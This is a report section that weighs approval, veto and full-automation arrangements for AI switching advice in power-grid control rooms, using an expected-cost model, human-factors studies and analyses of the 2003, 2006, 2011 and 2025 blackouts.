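The right level of automation for opening the coupler depends on how often the operator and the software make mistakes, and on how serious each kind of mistake is. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a simple criterion for weighing these factors. They intended it mainly for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures, but it can also be used to compare modes of automation.

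### The expected-value criterion

The method multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A decision can go wrong in two ways: nobody acts on a real problem (a miss), or somebody acts when there is no problem (a false action). If correct decisions cost nothing, the sum is:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-action rate × cost of a needless action

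Here p is the probability that a case involves a real problem. The full method also allows for the benefits of correct decisions.

The figures in this grid example are invented. Each case is one forecast that an operator or an AI assistant has to check. In one case out of 100, a line will overload unless somebody switches, so p is 0.01. A miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units and a needless switch as a loss of 20. An operator working alone misses 10% of real overloads and switches needlessly in 2% of the other cases. An AI assistant acting alone misses 4% of real overloads and switches needlessly in 8% of the other cases.

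Operator: 0.01 × 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 20 = 1.40

AI: 0.01 × 0.04 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0.08 × 20 = 1.98

The AI misses less than half as many overloads as the operator but costs more per case, because 99 cases in 100 have no overload and it can switch needlessly in any of them. It becomes the better choice once p, the share of cases with an overload, passes about 2%. At that point there is one overload for about every 50 other cases, which matches the ratio between the cost of a missed overload and the cost of a needless switch.

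### Sharing the decision

At the approval and veto levels, the AI proposes an action and the operator responds. Suppose operators respond like this:

| Proposal | Approve | Reject | Do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Needless | 30% | 60% | 10% |

An unanswered proposal opens the coupler only at the veto level. The example assumes that operators do nothing when the AI proposes nothing.

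At the approval level, the AI proposes a remedy for 96% of real overloads and operators approve 90% of those proposals, which leaves 13.6% of overloads without a remedy. The same steps give the other figures:

| Arrangement | Real overloads missed | Needless switching in other cases | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 10% | 2% | 1.40 |
| AI alone | 4% | 8% | 1.98 |
| Approval level | 13.6% | 2.4% | 1.84 |
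| Veto level | 6.9% | 3.2% | 1.32 |

The two shared levels treat a "yes" or a "no" the same way, so they differ only when the operator leaves a proposal unanswered. In 100,000 cases, operators would leave about 67 right proposals and 792 needless ones unanswered. The veto level acts on all of these. It avoids 67 misses, a saving of about 67,000 units, and adds 792 needless switches, a loss of about 16,000. The veto level therefore does better overall, even though more than nine in ten of the unanswered proposals are needless.

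Approval gives worse results than leaving the operator alone, because the AI has to propose a remedy and the operator has to approve it. Operators who also looked for overloads themselves would catch some that the AI had missed, which would improve the results at both levels. This is a reason for operators to study the default plan before looking at the proposals, as TenneT's operators did with GridOptions.

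The AI in this example makes about eight needless proposals for every right one. An operator who saw this every day might soon take all the proposals less seriously, so the 90% approval rate for right proposals is probably optimistic. Reducing the needless proposals could improve the operator's decisions as well as the AI's.

### How the answer changes

Suppose operators become complacent and reject only 20% of needless proposals instead of 60%, and approve 70%. The cost of approval rises to 2.47 and the cost of veto to 1.96. The gap stays the same because operators leave as many proposals unanswered as before, so requiring approval does not make up for complacency. With these figures, the company would do better to leave the operator alone.

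The penalty for a needless switch matters more to the choice between the levels. If it is 200 instead of 20, and operators respond as they did at first, the overall penalty is 6.11 with approval, 7.02 with veto and only 4.96 with the operator alone. Approval has a lower overall penalty than veto once the penalty for a needless switch exceeds about 85 units. This is a numerical reason to limit the veto level to couplers that operators can safely close again.

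The company could also reduce the number of unanswered proposals, for example by sending them to a second operator after two minutes. If somebody answered every proposal, and gave the same answers at both levels, approval and veto would lead to the same switching.

### How people handle approval and veto

In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios. In each one, either an air traffic controller's instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. Pilots often failed to notice the problem and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time.

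They were most likely to miss a problem when the automation did more than they expected. A grid assistant could cause the same difficulty by proposing a plan to open one coupler and close another. An operator who checked only the first action would approve both.

The 206 airline pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly favoured approval, where automation cannot act without their consent, mostly because they wanted to stay in control. Their preference shifted towards letting the automation act first when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Grid operators would probably also leave more proposals unanswered when time was short or workload was high, which strengthens the case for veto.

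A veto is hard to use well, too. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to resolve imagined incidents together. Controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, and doing so added to their work. If they waited, they had to take over a situation that might already be deteriorating. Dekker and Woods point out that the list of levels does not help people decide when to intervene.

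This was a broader kind of supervision than a veto on one action, but an operator at the veto level faces a similar choice. In the coupler example, the software will act at 14:10 to prevent an overload at 14:20. An operator who vetoes the plan at 14:03 may reject a good remedy on little evidence. If the operator waits until 14:09 for another contingency analysis and then vetoes, only 11 minutes remain to find and carry out an alternative.

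The veto level does better in a simulation of a nuclear emergency. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes how Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki modelled part of the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube at levels 5, 6 and 7. The veto level had the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 gave the lowest workload. The operators were simulated too, so these results, like those of the coupler calculation, depend on assumptions about how people respond.

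### What the sums leave out

The calculation assumes that operators approve 30% of needless proposals whatever the cause of the mistake. But the operator and the AI may rely on the same faulty grid model. Suppose a faulty model causes a quarter of the needless proposals, and operators approve 90% of those but only 10% of the rest. The average is still 30%, although operators reject only 10% of the needless proposals caused by the model. If a storm then doubles the model's share of the mistakes, operators will approve 50% of needless proposals.

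Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average. Suppose one needless switch in 10,000 starts a cascade that costs a million units. This raises the average cost of a needless switch from 20 units to 120, so approval becomes better than veto. The company would need to observe about 30,000 needless switches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one cascade. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. A company might, for instance, reject any arrangement that could black out a region, however low its average cost.

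The operator's own rates may also worsen over the years as skills fade, but there is little evidence on by how much. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, analysed 35 studies of automation that can change its level during use, and none measured long-term skill retention.

Nobody has measured the necessary rates for grid AI, and the evaluation of GridOptions included no poor plans for operators to reject. Laboratory studies do not always supply these rates either. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment in which students had 45 seconds to override an aid that managed faults. When the aid failed, it gave no support, so the students had no bad proposal to veto.

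A grid company could collect better figures in its training simulator. It would need to mix correct and unnecessary proposals in realistic proportions, and record how often operators approved, rejected or ignored each kind on a quiet evening and during a storm.

### Levels that change with the situation

A storm makes overloads more likely, which can change the best arrangement even if every other figure stays the same. With the original costs and response rates, the expected cost per case is:

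| Probability of a real overload | Operator alone | Approval | Veto | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 1.64 |
| 1% | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.32 | 1.98 |
| 5% | 5.38 | 7.26 | 4.05 | 3.52 |

Relying on the operator alone gives the lowest expected loss when overloads are very rare, and relying on the AI alone does so when they are common. A real storm would change the error rates as well as the frequency of overloads, and could make the AI much less reliable if its training covered mainly ordinary days.

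Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation. Inagaki describes three kinds of trigger:

- **Events.** The level changes when something specific happens, such as the loss of a second line.
- **Measurements.** The system monitors the operator's performance, workload or physical signs such as heart rate.
- **Models.** The system predicts when the operator will have too much to do.

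Events are the simplest trigger to implement, but they may not reflect how busy a particular operator is. Measurements are more specific to the individual, but operators may dislike constant monitoring, and a trigger based on falling performance may bring help only after the operator has begun to struggle.

### Trading authority

Inagaki uses "trading" to mean that control of a task passes back and forth between a person and a computer, and "sharing" to mean that they work on it at the same time. Trading requires a decision about who may start a handover. Under a common principle in automation design, the human always has final authority. But William Rouse, who helped develop adaptive automation, argued in 1988 that the people who most need help may have too little attention left to ask for it.

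Inagaki examined this problem mathematically for an aircraft whose engine fails during take-off. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and otherwise to continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only a second or two to recognise and understand the alert, decide, and begin to stop if necessary.

The model allows for false alerts, and for pilots who misunderstand the situation or hesitate. It compares the expected loss from each way of assigning authority after an alert sounds. Inagaki proved that, under these assumptions, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the circumstances.

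Inagaki found that pilots could keep authority throughout only if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" as well as reporting the engine failure, because pilots can misinterpret the alert. In a 1999 experiment, however, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as trading authority did.

On the grid, the last time to decide plays a similar role to V1. For the coupler it was 14:14, so the software could wait until then and start if the operator had not objected. This would be the veto level with the longest useful time to object. Inagaki uses the same logic to place automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters at level 6, since the system warns the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

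The take-off proof covers a pilot's choice between two actions, with V1 known to the crew in advance. It does not settle the question for grids, where an operator may have several remedies and the deadline comes from a forecast that could be wrong. The software would also have to check that the operator had not already begun a different remedy by telephone.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, regard automation that can take authority in an emergency as necessary for safety, but caution that people will not necessarily accept it.

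### Does adaptive automation work?

In Johnson's meta-analysis, adaptive automation improved task performance by an average of 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by 0.50. Measures of safety, including how people handled failures, improved by 0.30 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). Automation that responded to the operator's state helped most, while automation that stepped in when performance fell helped least and had the least consistent results.

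These averages combine comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with manual work. O'Hara and Higgins point out that if adaptive automation beats manual work, the benefit may come from having automation at all rather than from adapting it. They found the same problem in several individual experiments. In addition, most participants were students using simple simulations.

In a better comparison from 2009, Parasuraman and others had students supervise several unmanned vehicles with no automation, with fixed automation, or with adaptive automation, which came on when the students were detecting too few changes on a map. The students detected the most changes and reported the lowest workload with adaptive automation, but their situation awareness was no better than with fixed automation.

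O'Hara and Higgins found only one study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people notice when automation fails. In Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), automation usually monitored an aircraft's engines in a flight simulation, but some participants had to take over this job for a while. Their later monitoring of the automation improved by about 66%. This supports giving grid operators regular periods of work without an assistant, although one experiment with non-professionals is weak evidence for control rooms.

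Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, found less benefit. They tested adaptable automation, which lets the person decide when to change the division of work, in a simulated chemical plant. In normal operation, it performed better than a fixed intermediate level of automation and came closer to the performance of full automation. It did not improve situation awareness or fault handling, so the trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures remained. An earlier experiment with 101 students had found no difference between adaptable and intermediate automation.

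In one experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, switching between levels of automation harmed performance when people were already busy, which is also when a grid company would most want the software to take on more work. Inagaki cites another experiment in which control of a tracking task alternated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance.

Asking before a change may make it less disruptive. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested 24 US Army aviators on a simple simulation with four simultaneous tasks. When predicted workload crossed a threshold, the software either took over a task or suggested that the aviator hand it over. When aviators made the handover themselves, they understood the situation better and relied on the automation more appropriately. Displays that explained what the software was doing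 increased their workload.

The software in this experiment predicted workload from a scripted scenario, so it avoided the errors a real system would make when estimating how busy someone was. Vogl and colleagues also acknowledge that a forced handover may be better when time is short, because it spares an overloaded person a decision.

A grid operator could approve a change in the level of automation instead of approving each switching action. At the start of a storm, for example, the operator could allow the software to open three named couplers at the veto level until midnight. The operator would then decide once how much authority to give the software, while there was still time to think. The control room would need a clear display of the current level and a plan for handing the work back if the software failed before midnight.

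If software changed the level automatically, the rule would also have to prevent rapid switching. In the example, veto becomes cheaper than approval when the probability of an overload passes about 0.24%, so a forecast that hovered around that value could change the level every few minutes. To prevent this, the company might move to veto above 0.5% and return to approval only below 0.1%. It would have to run its own trials to find a suitable gap between the thresholds and a minimum time at each level, since O'Hara and Higgins found no research that establishes how long a level should last.

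## How grid operators have lost track of the system

Approving or vetoing an action protects the grid only if the operator knows what state the grid is in. Operators lost track of that state before or during four large disturbances between 2003 and 2025. Official investigators did not name AI advice as a cause of any of the four, but an AI assistant would have to work with the same kinds of data, models and protective equipment.

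### Ohio, 14 August 2003: the alarms stop

FirstEnergy ran the high-voltage grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO was its reliability coordinator. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, each lost a program it relied on to detect problems, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

At 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with too large an error because its model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes, corrected the model, and went to lunch without switching the trigger back on. Staff noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had tripped, but the model still showed it as in service, so the program failed again. A MISO operator then mistakenly told an engineer that this line was in service. The state estimator and contingency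 analysis did not return to normal until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. Measurements kept arriving from the field, but they no longer set off alarms, and the system had no way to warn operators that the alarms had failed. Two servers then broke down, at 14:41 and 14:54, and automatically paged the computer staff. The staff restarted one server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working.

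| Time | What the grid did | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected | No alarm. The neighbouring company AEP phoned to ask about it at 14:32, but they found no sign of it |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touched a tree and tripped at 44% of its rating | Nothing |
| 15:19 | No major change | AEP phoned again to confirm the earlier trip. An operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem |
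| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touched a tree and tripped at 88% of its rating | Nothing from their screens. Power station staff soon phoned about voltage spikes |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton tripped for good | At 15:42 an operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick" |
| 15:45 | Smaller lines were failing | The shift supervisor told a manager that they seemed to be losing the system |
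| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line tripped, starting the cascade | They knew the grid was in trouble but had not declared an emergency |

The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of demand and affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario.

The operators received plenty of evidence by telephone, but it contradicted their screens, and they trusted the screens. Different people took the calls and rarely passed the information on. The control room had no shared electronic log and no wall diagram of the network, and the operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall.

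Just before the first of the three lines tripped for good at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 contingencies. Afterwards it no longer met the N-1 rule, and the operators had 30 minutes to fix this. The next line failed 26 minutes after the first, so even operators who knew about the first loss immediately might have followed the rules and still run out of time.

The operators could still have limited the damage. The Task Force found in simulations that cutting 500 to 1,000 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the trip that started the cascade. By 15:46, the operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 MW, and it may already have been too late.

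### Germany, 4 November 2006: a busbar coupling that backfired

A shipyard on the river Ems needed to move a cruise ship under a 380-kilovolt line in northern Germany. E.ON Netz, the transmission system operator, agreed to switch off both circuits of the line at 01:00 on 5 November. Its neighbours, RWE and TenneT, checked that their grids could handle the outage.

The shipyard then asked to move the work forward to 22:00 on 4 November. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed on 3 November but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 the next day, according to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of transmission system operators in continental Europe. By 19:00 it was too late to reduce electricity trade across the Dutch border, which the companies had planned to do for the original time.

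Before opening the line, staff at E.ON Netz judged from experience, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 rule. RWE ran a calculation, but it left out failures inside E.ON Netz's grid. E.ON Netz opened the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39, which sent over 600 MW more through another line, between E.ON Netz's substation at Landesbergen and RWE's at Wehrendorf.

The protective equipment at the Landesbergen end of that line would trip it at 3,000 amperes, but the equipment at the Wehrendorf end would trip it at 2,100. The operators at E.ON Netz did not take the lower figure into account.

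At 22:08, RWE phoned to ask for urgent action because the current had passed its warning level of 1,795 amperes. The operators at E.ON Netz expected that closing the coupler between two busbars at Landesbergen would reduce the current by about 80 amperes. They closed it at 22:10:11 without calculating the effect or consulting RWE. UCTE's later simulation showed that closing the coupler had raised the current by 67 amperes.

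The line tripped two seconds later. Other lines followed, and by 22:10:28 the continental grid had split into three parts. The western part was about 9,000 MW short, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz. Many small generators then disconnected, which made the shortage worse. The western companies cut off about 17,000 MW of demand, mostly automatically, and more than 15 million households lost power.

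UCTE concluded that the coupling "cannot be considered as a cause", because the grid was already insecure. Its simulations showed that from 21:40 onwards, losing either of two other lines would have tripped the same line at once. The more important mistake was therefore opening the line over the river without a calculation, half an hour before the coupling.

Only a few transmission companies in the western part of the grid knew within 10 to 20 minutes that it had split between west and east, and most did not learn until the next day that it had split into three parts. In the north-eastern part, which had too much power, wind farms that had disconnected began to reconnect automatically, and the transmission companies could not stop them.

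Even so, after several failed attempts, the companies rejoined the three parts within 38 minutes. Each company acted on its own view of the grid. UCTE thought coordinating first would have taken much longer and might have split the grid further, so operators can sometimes do better by acting on a partial picture than by waiting for a complete one.

### Arizona and California, 8 September 2011: unfamiliar neighbours

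A technician at an Arizona Public Service substation was working through a list of switching steps. He wrote the completion time of step 6 beside step 8, then continued from step 9, skipping a switch he needed to close. At 15:27:39 the mistake tripped a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,391 MW towards California.

The grid should have withstood this loss. A joint inquiry by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC (2012) found that the loss set off an 11-minute disturbance that left 2.7 million customers without power. A customer usually means one meter, so the number of people affected was higher. The affected companies lost about 7,800 MW of load, including all of San Diego's.

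Some of the power that the line had carried moved to the smaller lines of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in southern California, but most moved to a group of lines along the coast. A protection scheme near the San Onofre nuclear power station would disconnect San Diego from the coastal lines if their combined current reached 8,000 amperes.

| Time | What the grid did | Current on the coastal lines | What operators knew |
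|---|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The 500-kilovolt line tripped | 5,900 amperes | Arizona's operators expected to restore it within minutes. Imperial's could not see that it had tripped |
| 15:28:16 | Two of Imperial's transformers tripped within a second of each other | 6,600 amperes | California's grid operator could not see this. The reliability coordinator could, but was waiting for the line to return |
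| 15:32:10 | A third Imperial transformer tripped | Up to 7,800 amperes | Imperial had foreseen this, but its remedy took about 10 minutes |
| About 15:38 | The San Onofre scheme disconnected San Diego | Above the 8,000-ampere trigger | None of the affected companies had studied the effect of the scheme on the wider grid |

The time of the last step comes from NERC (2012).

The alternating currents at the line's two ends had drifted too far out of step for the equipment to reconnect it safely, and there was not enough generation available to bring them back within the allowed difference. Arizona's operators could not see this on their displays, so they wrongly told the coordinator to expect the line back soon. The coordinator gave no orders throughout the disturbance.

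Studies by Imperial's operators had indicated that losing the Arizona line would not affect their transformers. When the line tripped, the loss immediately pushed two of them to 130% of their normal rating. Within three seconds, the transformers' readings had exceeded the metering equipment's range, so the operators could not tell how serious the overload was. Relays set to trip the transformers at about 127% disconnected them within 40 seconds.

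The third transformer lasted longer only because Imperial had mistakenly set its relay at 207% of the normal rating instead of the intended 120%. At 120%, it would have tripped almost immediately after the other two.

FERC and NERC also simulated an extra 600 MW of generation in the Imperial Valley, balanced by 600 MW less in Arizona. Losing the line would then have loaded the first two transformers to only about 111%, and they would not have tripped. Operators would have had to make this change before the line was lost, but their studies showed no danger, so they had no reason to.

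### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: ninety seconds

In the half hour before the Iberian blackout, control room operators in Spain and France were dealing with oscillations, repeated swings in power and voltage across the grid. Some of the steps they took to reduce these swings also raised the voltage in Spain.

The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on both grids. Practically every customer on the mainland lost power. Restoring it took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

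ENTSO-E (2026), which succeeded UCTE, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found several causes rather than a single one: oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, differences in how voltage was regulated, rapid cuts in generators' output, and generators disconnecting. Reactive power is the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so when they disconnect because the voltage is too high, it can rise further and make others disconnect.

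The panel called the inability to control high voltage a "key" factor, according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* reports that small solar installations can be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission grid is within its limits, and that many of their inverters disconnected on the day of the blackout. An operator watching only the transmission grid could therefore see acceptable voltages while generation was already disconnecting from the local networks.

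### Would the levels have predicted it?

The four events show different ways operators can lose track of a grid, although most involved more than one. Each row pairs a cause with the event that shows it most clearly.

| Cause | Clearest case | Time available | Would the levels have predicted it? | Likely effect of an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | 2003 | 60 minutes from the first of the three line losses to the cascade | The ten levels would not, but the four stages partly would | Could help or hide the problem, depending on its data |
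| Unchecked action | 2006 | 31 minutes from opening the river line to the cascade | No | Could help |
| Automation with unknown behaviour | 2011 | 11 minutes | No | Could hide the problem if its model had the same gaps |
| Events too fast for anyone | 2025 | 90 seconds | Only that approval would be too slow | None during the collapse, possibly some beforehand |

FirstEnergy's operators chose and ordered their own switching, so they would have rated near level 1 of the ten levels. That rating would not have predicted what happened. The four stages are more useful because they show that software had taken over most of the work of noticing changes. The routine-failure trade-off then correctly predicts that operators who depend on alarms will do badly when the alarms fail. Students in Skitka's experiment also did badly when their aid failed to alert them.

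However, neither the levels nor the stages indicate whether a failure will be visible. The alarm software lost a function, which Skraaning and Jamieson would call an elementary failure. Operators can often see such failures at once, but here 88 minutes passed before anyone in the control room told the computer staff about it.

An AI assistant could have helped if it had read the field measurements directly, since these were still arriving. It could have pointed out that a major line was carrying no power, or connected the phone calls that different operators had received. But an assistant that relied on the alarm list would have found nothing wrong. At MISO, an assistant that used the last good state estimate would have relied on data up to two and a half hours old. It might have tested a switching plan against that estimate and found it safe, which would have misinformed the operators while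 making them more confident.

E.ON Netz had too little automated analysis. Unlike most companies in UCTE, it did not run contingency analysis at regular intervals, and its control room had no tool to do so automatically. The levels-of-automation trade-off does not cover an operator who acts without doing a calculation first.

The ten levels also assume that the computer proposes an action and the person judges it. In 2006 the operators came up with the action themselves and needed a computer to check it. An AI assistant could do this without any authority to act, but the scale has no level for that role.

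Software would most clearly have helped in this event. A calculation would probably have shown that closing the coupler would raise the current. The operators had about two minutes between RWE's call and closing the coupler. The best systems Huang and colleagues tested typically finish a task in under half a minute, although they weren't tested in a live emergency.

The assistant might not have provided a solution. If it had used the 3,000-ampere setting from E.ON Netz's end of the line, it would have overestimated how much more current the line could carry by 900 amperes. Changing the output of power stations would have taken at least 15 minutes. A check at 21:30 would have helped the operators more, because they could still have left the river line in service then.

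Imperial's relays tripped the transformers and then reported it to Imperial, which put them at level 7. For California's grid operator, which could not see that the transformers had tripped, the same action was closer to level 10. A level describes what a computer tells one particular person, but on a shared grid the people who need to know may work for several companies.

The level of automation also doesn't show whether anyone has studied what the automation will do. The San Onofre scheme worked like the remedial action schemes that companies plan for particular equipment losses, but its owner classed it as a safety net for rare emergencies and had not studied its effect on the wider grid. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX faced a similar problem with MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software.

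An AI assistant using Imperial's studies would probably have repeated the mistake in them, because the model used in the studies was incomplete. It could have simulated thousands of contingencies and still reported that the transformers were safe.

With better data, an assistant could have recommended more generation in the Imperial Valley before the line tripped. Afterwards, it would have had less than 40 seconds to save the first two transformers, too little time for an operator to check and approve a plan. It could still have helped the coordinator by calculating that the line would not return soon. The coordinator already knew the transformers had tripped, so the error was a failure to project what would happen next rather than a lack of data.

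The ten levels of automation correctly imply that an operator's approval or veto would have come too late in a 90-second collapse. Only preset functions could have acted in time.

But raising the level of automation is not enough. The protection on each solar inverter already disconnected it without approval, and this protected the equipment. The danger came from many devices disconnecting together while the voltage was rising. The scale rates each device separately, so it cannot show how devices will behave as a group.

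An AI assistant might have helped during the earlier oscillations by testing whether each step to calm them would raise the voltage too far. But an assistant that checked only line loadings, as GridOptions does in its initial search, could have hidden the problem by recommending a switching action that reduced the load on a line but brought the grid closer to a voltage collapse.

### What the investigations leave open

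The investigators used telephone recordings, logs and interviews to work out what operators knew, and these sources sometimes conflict. A FirstEnergy operator's log has an entry for 14:14 that mentions the loss of alarms, but nobody has established whether the operator wrote it then or later. If the operator wrote it at 14:14, one person knew about the failure almost an hour and a half before anyone told the computer staff, and the main problem was communication rather than missing data.

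FirstEnergy also said it learned of the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line after MISO phoned at 15:36, but the Task Force found no evidence in the recordings or logs that the operators knew of it before the blackout.

E.ON Netz said its operators did not know about the lower protection setting at Wehrendorf. But RWE said it had supplied the figure when the companies exchanged data, most recently in 2003, and had mentioned the settings again in a call less than half an hour before the line tripped. Both accounts could be true, because an operator may not use a figure in a decision even if it is in the company's records and was mentioned on the phone.

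These cases also cannot show how often automation causes operators to lose track of the grid. Investigators study major failures in detail, but rarely the days when an alarm or a contingency analysis prevents one. The control rooms differed in staffing, training, equipment and rules as well as in automation, so comparing them does not test the trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails.

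No published study appears to have measured grid operators' situation awareness while they used AI advice, though experiments could do so. Neither the evaluation of GridOptions nor the Nordic survey measured it, and an operator can trust a tool and find it easy to use without knowing which lines are out of service.

Researchers could adapt Kaber and Endsley's method by pausing a grid simulator and asking operators which lines were open, whether the grid met the N-1 rule and what would happen after the next loss. Only some of the operators would have an assistant. To cover the failures of 2003 and 2011, some sessions would need to include old data, a missing line or an incorrect relay setting, with no message announcing the fault.

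There also appears to be no public account of an AI system contributing to a grid disturbance in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that such systems are safe, since few control rooms use them to choose switching actions. Investigators might also miss an AI's part in an incident. The telephone recordings from 2003 preserved what people told FirstEnergy's operators, but such recordings would not show what an AI assistant had displayed, how old its data was or which results it had left out. A control room would have to store that information separately.
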